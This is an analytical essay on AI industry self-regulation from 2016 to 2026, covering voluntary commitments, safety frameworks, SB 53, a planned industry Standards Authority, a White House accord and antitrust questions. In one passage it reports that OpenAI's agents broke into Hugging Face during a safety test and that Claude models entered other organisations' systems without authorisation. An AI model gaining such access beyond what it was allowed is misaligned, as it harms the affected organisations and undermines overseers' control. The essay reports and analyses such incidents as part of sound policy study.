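The first institutions for AI safety appeared before anyone sold access to a large language model. On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to do research and recommend best practices on topics such as fairness, transparency and reliability. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* traces the partnership to conversations among the five companies' research scientists over the previous year. The companies held five of the ten board seats, and academics and people from non-profits were to hold the rest.

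Membership imposed no obligations. The researchers who began the talks may have acted out of concern, but the companies also had commercial reasons. Amazon's representative hoped to "improve customer trust", and Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought the Partnership was partly meant to calm public fears. The five companies were already using AI to compete in consumer electronics and business software. This fits the legitimacy explanation, except that the founders were very large companies rather than start-ups. Membership was also not very exclusive, since the Partnership had more than 100 partners by 2019, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*.

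### OpenAI's early promises

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, made a more specific promise in its 2018 charter. It feared a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

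OpenAI's promise to help a qualifying rival was unenforceable, because OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival qualified. But a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would be unlikely to offer to help one. OpenAI also had little to sell. Clark (2018), of OpenAI, testified to Congress that April and listed its contributions as algorithms, tools for researchers, policy work, safety research and a system that played the computer game Dota 2. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it repeated that it would merge with a qualifying rival even if its investors got nothing.

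In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abusive posts. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), reports that it released the others in stages while it and outside partners studied misuse, and found minimal evidence of it. The delay cost OpenAI little revenue, since it was not yet selling access to its models, and other developers had no obligation to do the same.

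Staged release was also easy to defeat. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the model's weights (its trained parameters). *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

Companies abandoned some of their early promises as the market grew. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google withdrew this promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. This is weaker evidence than Google's reversal because a mission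 statement is not a rule.

### The White House asks for commitments

After ChatGPT's launch, governments took the initiative. In July 2023, when the market for models was highly concentrated, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to:

- try to make their own models misbehave before release (red-teaming)
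- share information about risks
- protect unreleased weights
- reward outsiders who found flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- report their models' abilities and limits
- research risks to society
- apply AI to major social problems

Eight more companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. The commitments included no penalties for breaking them and no way to check compliance.

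The White House's voluntary AI commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company behind the frontier could have signed without taking on any duty for its models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it also applied to smaller developers such as Cohere and Stability AI.

The companies had also promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards. That same July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members have agreed to share safety information with one another, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

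### If a model can do this, then the company must do that

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, traces the idea of a frontier safety policy to its own work in 2023. That September, Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had developed with METR. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year.

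These policies consist of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models during development. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place or, if it can't, stop. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because it requires little of the company until a model reaches the threshold.

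At least one of these rules has taken effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had reached a threshold, so it tightened security around the weights and made it harder for users to get round the model's restrictions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

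### Promises at Bletchley and Seoul

Six companies published their safety policies before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. At the summit, four developers agreed to let the government's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the institute pre-release access (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

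In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies, including Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. This promise was much stronger than those the White House had obtained, but each company set its own level, and nobody could punish a company that exceeded it.

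Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. As of December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to Zhang and colleagues. Based on a comparison of the lists of signatories and frameworks, the other eight were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The five developers with the most computing power all published one. Under Olson's argument about collective action, we would expect the firms with the most at stake to do this work, but a company far behind the frontier also has less to write about.

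The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the commitments at Seoul. In December 2024 they joined 15 other Chinese companies in a separate pledge to test models before releasing them. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a voluntary standard sets minimum requirements only for those who sign it.

### Scoring the White House signatories

Wang and colleagues examined how well the 16 White House signatories had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and searched each company's publications for evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

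| Signed | Scores (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

These are the study's detailed scores. Its text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37 per cent each, but only the detailed scores reproduce its averages.

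The first seven signatories did much better than the later ones. Six of them were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and with so few companies, we can't separate the effect of early commitment from that of Forum membership, size or having a frontier model. The seventh, Inflection, scored no better than the lowest companies in the September group, which is not surprising because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

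Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 23 per cent, or 17 per cent if Palantir gets no credit, as in the study's text. They scored best on marking AI-generated audio and images, at 92 per cent, but many got full marks because they make neither. That commitment accounts for 4 of the 30 indicators, so a company that makes neither could score 13 per cent without doing anything.

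A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and they have good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights. The scoring can also be generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with NCMEC and the charity Thorn, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct, which probably favours large companies with staff to write reports.

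They also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Researchers have no record of harm from AI models comparable to the emissions data that King and Lenox used to test Responsible Care.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks published after the Seoul summit. They rated each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

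| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | Nvidia | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18 per cent. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since other industries took decades to develop such practices. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could have promised much more without devising new commitments. G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write G42's framework.

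Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words like "severe" that outsiders can't measure. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody had yet identified. Many promises were also discretionary, such as that the company "may consider" a pause.

Two companies weakened parts of their frameworks during the study. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's new version let it justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach but required them to explain why publicly, so the two companies also seem to have fallen short of that promise.

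A published framework also doesn't show what a company does in practice. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety report it had committed to, while another company may take precautions it never mentions. The nuclear industry's inspectors could see what each plant did because they spent two weeks there. Among the AI companies, G42 and Anthropic came closest to this kind of inspection. G42 promised annual outside audits of whether it followed its framework, and Anthropic promised a roughly annual review that covered procedures but not results.

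### From promises to legal duties

Wildeford describes a common route from voluntary rule to law, in which one company writes a policy, governments persuade others to make similar promises, the practice spreads, and legislators then require it. Courts can also enforce a practice without a new law, because they often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with similar companies.

Frontier safety policies followed this route in two years. The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, but those that don't sign must prove it some other way. Signatories must write a safety framework, define tiers of risk and report serious incidents, within two days if an incident badly disrupts critical infrastructure. Most leading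 American developers signed, though xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. IBM and Mistral, which had published no framework after Seoul, signed.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener proposed it after the governor vetoed his stricter bill in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly identical text but allows 72 hours for reporting incidents. It takes effect in 2027.

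Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This adds a penalty to the Seoul promises, which had none, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a court would struggle to find that a company had violated a clause about what it "may consider". For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.002 per cent of a year's sales, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more.

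### Exemptions for small developers

Both laws set thresholds that exempt most small developers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties.

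A revenue threshold limits how much a fixed cost can hurt small firms. In the earlier example of a $100 million testing programme, SB 53 would exempt the small firm from its main duties. Because the threshold is $500 million, the programme could take at most a fifth of a covered company's revenue. Writing and following a framework probably costs far less than $100 million. The exemption makes it harder to argue that legislators meant to burden start-ups, but a company nearing $500 million in revenue still faces a new cost that its larger rivals can absorb more easily.

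The disadvantage of a revenue threshold is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. OpenAI would have been far below the threshold when it launched ChatGPT. As with DNA suppliers, a criminal can look for the company that takes the fewest precautions.

A computing threshold is tied more closely to the model, but the significance of a fixed threshold changes each year. If the computing power used to train leading models keeps growing fourfold a year, a developer that keeps pace will go from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 20 months. Cheaper computing will bring more developers over both thresholds, while better training methods will let others build equally capable models below them.

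### Which motive fits which commitment

| Date | Step | Who started it | First participants | Market for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Partnership on AI | Researchers at five firms | Five companies | Hardly any |
| 2018–19 | OpenAI's charter and GPT-2 release | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hardly any |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | US government | Seven companies | Highly concentrated |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Companies | Four companies | Highly concentrated |
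| September 2023 | First scaling policy | METR and Anthropic | Anthropic | Highly concentrated |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | British and South Korean governments | 16 companies | Concentrated, but less so |
| 2025 | EU code and SB 53 | Legislators and officials | Most large developers | Concentrated, but less so |

Conviction is the best explanation for what OpenAI did in 2018 and 2019, since it had no sales to protect and faced no legal threat. But OpenAI also wrote in its charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology developed, so the same belief that led it to promise restraint also justified competing hard. Conviction also helps explain the first scaling policy, because METR and Anthropic developed it before any government had asked companies to publish thresholds.

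The threat of regulation explains the timing of the White House commitments better. Officials asked for them, the text presented them as a stopgap until regulation, and the vague wording required little of the companies. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, a concession makes a law less attractive, but these commitments made one more attractive by giving legislators a tested template. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, predicted this at the Seoul summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

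The model also predicts that companies will retreat from their commitments when the threat recedes. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but 12 companies published or updated frameworks that year, according to Bengio and colleagues. This counts somewhat against the threat explanation, but Europe and several American states were still preparing laws, and some updates were weaker than the versions they replaced. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards proved inadequate, citing collective action problems.

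There is less evidence that the commitments helped the industry grow. British ministers presented the Seoul commitments as a way to unlock AI's economic benefits, but by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week despite the companies' mediocre scores.

The growth argument is stronger as a claim about keeping trust than about winning it. Trout argues that one careless developer could cause an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island and set back the whole industry, so a shared safety regime could raise profits as well as protect the public. That is plausible, but growth figures would not show the benefit of avoiding such a disaster.

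## The AI industry bodies and pledges of 2026, and the charge of entrenchment

In July 2026, during a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The accident harmed more than one company's reputation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a testing incident and that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. By the end of September, three leading developers were planning a standards body, and six companies had signed safety pledges at the White House. This fits the reputation argument, under which new institutions should follow a scandal.

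### How three companies came to plan a standards body

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing one before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work on the body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

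The three companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order that did not win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

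On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Their tentative name for the body was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A Chinese journalist, Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarised the plan in detail. The Authority would:

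- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The third task could give a firmer meaning to the vague promises in the companies' frameworks and make it easier to compare companies.

The planners had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some people on the lists had not yet been asked. Barnes and Christiano both know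 the subject well, but METR tests companies' models, so it might one day seek the Authority's certificate.

Most of these details come from The Information's unnamed sources, and the plan could still change a great deal. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the plan, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body in response to public worry, whether or not it solves the problem.

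### Who decides what counts as frontier

The Authority would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. According to Li Jia, the planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round, but the standards could cover their models later if those models became capable enough.

Governments have already set or proposed several thresholds of their own. The European and Californian laws both contain them, and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses California's revenue figure of $500 million, according to the law firm Haug Partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability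 to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not authorise the government to require a licence for new models (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

Who pays for the Authority's rules depends heavily on whether its threshold is fixed or moves with the technology. Suppose it requires an expensive evaluation of any model that reaches a certain score on a test of cyber skills, and that only its founders' models reach that score today. If the best open-weight models stay as far behind as Epoch AI found in October 2026, they will reach a fixed threshold in about half a year, and models further behind will reach it later. If the Authority instead covers only the few most capable models at any time, the founders will pay nearly all the cost.

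A fixed line is easier to justify on safety grounds, because a model that can help with a cyberattack does not become harmless when a better one appears. But it is also the one that would burden the founders' rivals. The Authority could choose it for either reason, so outsiders could infer little about its motive from that choice.

### The brokers' regulator as a model

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members, which are American brokerage firms.

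FINRA's power comes from a statute. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers formed one the following year, and FINRA succeeded it in 2007. Membership was voluntary at first, but the law let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so a broker who stayed out had to pay the same prices as the public. In 1983 Congress required almost every firm that trades with the public to join.

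The law also protects brokers from their regulator. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and firms can appeal to the SEC if FINRA punishes them or refuses them membership. FINRA's rules must not burden competition more than the purposes of the securities laws require. Small firms have reserved seats on its board, where members from outside the industry outnumber those from within it. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without a chance of government review.

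| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | None | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers that trade with the public | Undecided | Six companies that chose to sign |
| Government supervision | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None planned | Task force meets the companies |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out | None |

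Without a statute, the Authority would resemble the brokers' association before 1983, except that it would have no legal right to charge outsiders more. Developers might still join if large customers or insurers asked for its certificate, as fire insurers did with Underwriters Laboratories. So far, nobody has reported such demands.

A private body without compulsory powers can't exclude anyone from the market directly, which reduces the danger of entrenchment. But a developer it rejects can't appeal to a public agency. Hydrolevel's experience with the boiler code shows that a private body can do harm just by issuing an opinion on its letterhead, as long as customers trust it.

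### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed four commitments at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) call the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

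These are almost certainly the same document. The date, the six companies and the four points all match, and Trump had used a different name earlier that day before posting the text as the Accord.

Zuckerberg was the main author of the accord. He discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before, and then with Huang, who helped gather support. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) attributes this account to anonymous sources who spoke separately to Semafor and Politico. So the chief promoters of the alternative were the two executives who had resisted new regulation and whose opposition had helped stall the government version of the Authority.

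Each company training frontier models is supposed to set up four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' abilities and alignment, during both training and use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks and the danger that a model will hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

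The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which the Authority was meant to do. The accord may therefore have been an attempt to make the Authority unnecessary, or at least to give Meta and Nvidia a say in its standards. This is a guess based on the two plans coming only days apart, and a company can take part in both.

The accord is more specific than the White House commitments of July 2023, mainly because it requires outside auditors. But it covers fewer subjects, and only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text. The five developers with the most computing power all signed in 2026.

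There is no penalty for breaking the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of a later law, but Trump has opposed new federal rules and said that AI companies should police themselves. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans.

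The accord initially had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

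Unless the Authority opens very soon, the companies will have to hire auditors before anyone has certified those auditors or agreed what they should check. Each company will also choose its own auditor. Responsible Care's outside audits worked on similar terms and had no discernible effect. AI audits could do better if the auditors test the models as well as the paperwork, but the four layers mostly cover whether a company's controls work as intended.

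Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, is a vice chair of the task force. He had accused companies seeking regulation and an antitrust exemption of wanting to keep out challengers. His role lets him follow how the accord develops, but he has no legal power to enforce it.

### How a safety standard could protect its authors

Critics of the Authority fear that it will make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Li Jia reports that some people in the industry worried that competitors, particularly open-weight developers, might be unable to help write the standards. Three features of the plan support this concern.

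The founding companies would write the test that their competitors might later have to pass. They could gain an advantage without cheating, because a company naturally thinks of danger in terms of the tests it already runs and the safeguards it already has. A standard based on its own practice will therefore require it to change little. AT&T had this advantage when the FCC wrote its equipment rules.

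Much of the cost would also be fixed, since even a small developer would need someone to run the evaluations, an auditor and a system for reporting incidents.

Open-weight developers also face a problem that money can't solve, because once they publish a model's weights, they can't monitor its use, block a suspicious customer or withdraw the model after an incident. A standard that assumes continuous monitoring would exclude open-weight models, just as the electrical code excluded plastic conduit. The White House accord already requires monitoring during use. Meta and Nvidia signed it despite having published open-weight models, so they presumably expect to meet that requirement somehow or interpret it loosely.

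There may be a good reason for such a rule, because it is harder to limit the damage from a dangerous model that anyone can copy. The Authority could instead require stricter testing before release in exchange for lighter duties afterwards. If it refused to consider this, the suspicion of entrenchment would be much stronger.

### Do the founders' replies hold up?

The founders can point out that they first asked for federal oversight. This is weaker evidence against the charge of entrenchment than it sounds, because a company that wants to exclude rivals may well want the government's help, as the vaccine makers seem to have wanted in 1902.

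Under a FINRA-like arrangement, however, a government agency could have struck down rules that burdened competition without good reason, and excluded developers could have appealed. A company that only wanted to exclude rivals would have had some reason to avoid such a review, but it would also have gained compulsory membership, a much more effective barrier than a voluntary certificate. On balance, the request counts slightly in the founders' favour. The lack of oversight in the current plan is weak evidence of their motives, because the White House left them to agree among themselves.

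Another reply is that some of the largest companies in the world, including Meta and Nvidia, resisted the plan, though they should have welcomed it if safety rules benefited all large firms. But Meta is a challenger in AI models, with less computing power than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict that a challenger resists. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, so it has a commercial reason to oppose anything that slows them down or reduces their number.

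Their resistance shows that the biggest technology companies are not acting as one cartel, whatever Huang meant when he said that developers were "moving together as one". The three founders' plan could still harm competition. Each side's position fits its commercial interests, though both sides may be sincere.

The third reply, that testing costs little compared with training, is more persuasive for frontier models than for cheap ones. If a full evaluation cost $5 million, it would add 1.5 per cent to the estimated $340 million cost of training GPT-4.5, but 93 per cent to the $5.4 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3. Including the cost of earlier experiments would lower both percentages, but the difference would remain large.

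| Cost of an evaluation | Added to GPT-4.5's training cost | Added to DeepSeek-V3's training cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 0.1% | 9% |
| $5 million | 1.5% | 93% |
| $20 million | 5.9% | 370% |

As training gets cheaper, a fixed evaluation cost will take up a growing share of a follower's budget. The Authority could reduce this burden by letting developers reuse its tests for free, as Microsoft does with PhotoDNA, or by charging fees in proportion to revenue, much as INPO charged per reactor. If it did neither, the Authority would be harder to defend.

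The plan to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round would spare them the initial cost, so for now the founders would be imposing the rule mainly on themselves. That counts against the entrenchment argument. But the excluded developers might have to follow the rules later without having had any part in writing them, as independent film producers did under the Production Code.

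The Authority would also have little influence over the rivals that matter most. The Chinese developers whose open-weight models are popular on OpenRouter have no obvious reason to join an American body. Lacking a certificate would hurt them only if American customers or officials insisted on one. As with DNA screening, this gap in coverage would also limit what the Authority could do for safety.

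So the charge of entrenchment is plausible but premature. Nobody has yet had to meet the Authority's standards, and the plan leaves open how it defines a frontier model, who votes, what the fees depend on, and whether open-weight models can comply. Those details would decide whether the charge is right.

### Anthropic's delay

While the companies were negotiating common standards, Anthropic adopted restraints of its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and he said that no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before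 using each new frontier model in its own research on improving capabilities.

The delay is hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs, since Anthropic bears the cost and its rivals gain time. Anthropic could still benefit commercially if customers and officials came to see it as the careful developer. It had also told prospective investors in its share offering that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which gives it a financial reason to avoid accidents. In February it had already dropped its promise to pause, so no binding rule required the delay, and its managers could reverse it as freely as they had chosen it.

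The six-week delay in training will probably make little difference to the industry as a whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length.

One company's delay has little effect if its competitors don't also wait. Suppose three developers are each equally likely to reach some dangerous capability on any day of the next 300. On average, the first will get there after 75 days. If one developer starts 42 days late, the average rises only to about 86 days, because one of the other two would often have been first anyway. The world gains about 11 days from that delay, but would gain the full 42 if all three developers waited.

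The forecasters' estimate is even lower than the one in this example, possibly in part because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay. The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Better security at Anthropic could still prevent theft of its weights, whatever its competitors do, so a small effect on timing doesn't make the delay worthless.

This is Olson's collective action problem again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that his company would slow down too. Two companies slowing down separately might achieve more than one, but neither can be sure that the other will keep its word, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to do so together.

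### An antitrust exemption for safety

Amodei's September request for an exemption concerned this kind of agreement. American courts generally treat an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce as illegal, and a good motive doesn't help much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. AI developers who agreed to delay their next models would be making a similar argument.

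Most other cooperation on safety carries much less legal risk. The members of the Frontier Model Forum already share safety information without an exemption. Under federal law, a court must weigh the benefits of a standards organisation's work against the harm to competition. If the organisation notifies the government in advance and later loses in court, it pays only actual damages, not triple. These protections cover the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. So the Authority could probably publish tests and certify auditors under existing law if it treated outsiders fairly.

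An exemption would therefore matter mainly for agreements to slow down or to refuse to deal with a developer that fails a test. Courts have accepted such conduct by financial self-regulators, but only when a public agency supervised it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private wires to two Texas securities firms, without telling the firms why or giving them a hearing. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court let the exchange fix brokers' commissions because the SEC had power over the rates and had used it.

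The three companies copied FINRA's form without the government supervision that makes FINRA's conduct lawful. If the Authority decided which developers could sell to banks or hospitals, it would run the same risk the exchange did in 1963.

Congress could grant a narrower exemption than the one Ferguson fears. The Defense Production Act, for instance, has given companies a defense against antitrust claims if they acted under a voluntary agreement that the government had sponsored and monitored. Medical suppliers used such an agreement during the Covid-19 pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI could cover the length of a pause and the safety conditions for ending it, while forbidding developers to discuss prices, customers or the treatment of rivals.

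The danger to competition would be greatest if the same companies received a broad exemption and also controlled the test. Salop and Scheffman's model has a single dominant firm, whereas Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with one another. If a costly standard weakened smaller developers, the three might compete away much of the gain through lower prices or better models. An agreement to limit output could let them keep that gain.
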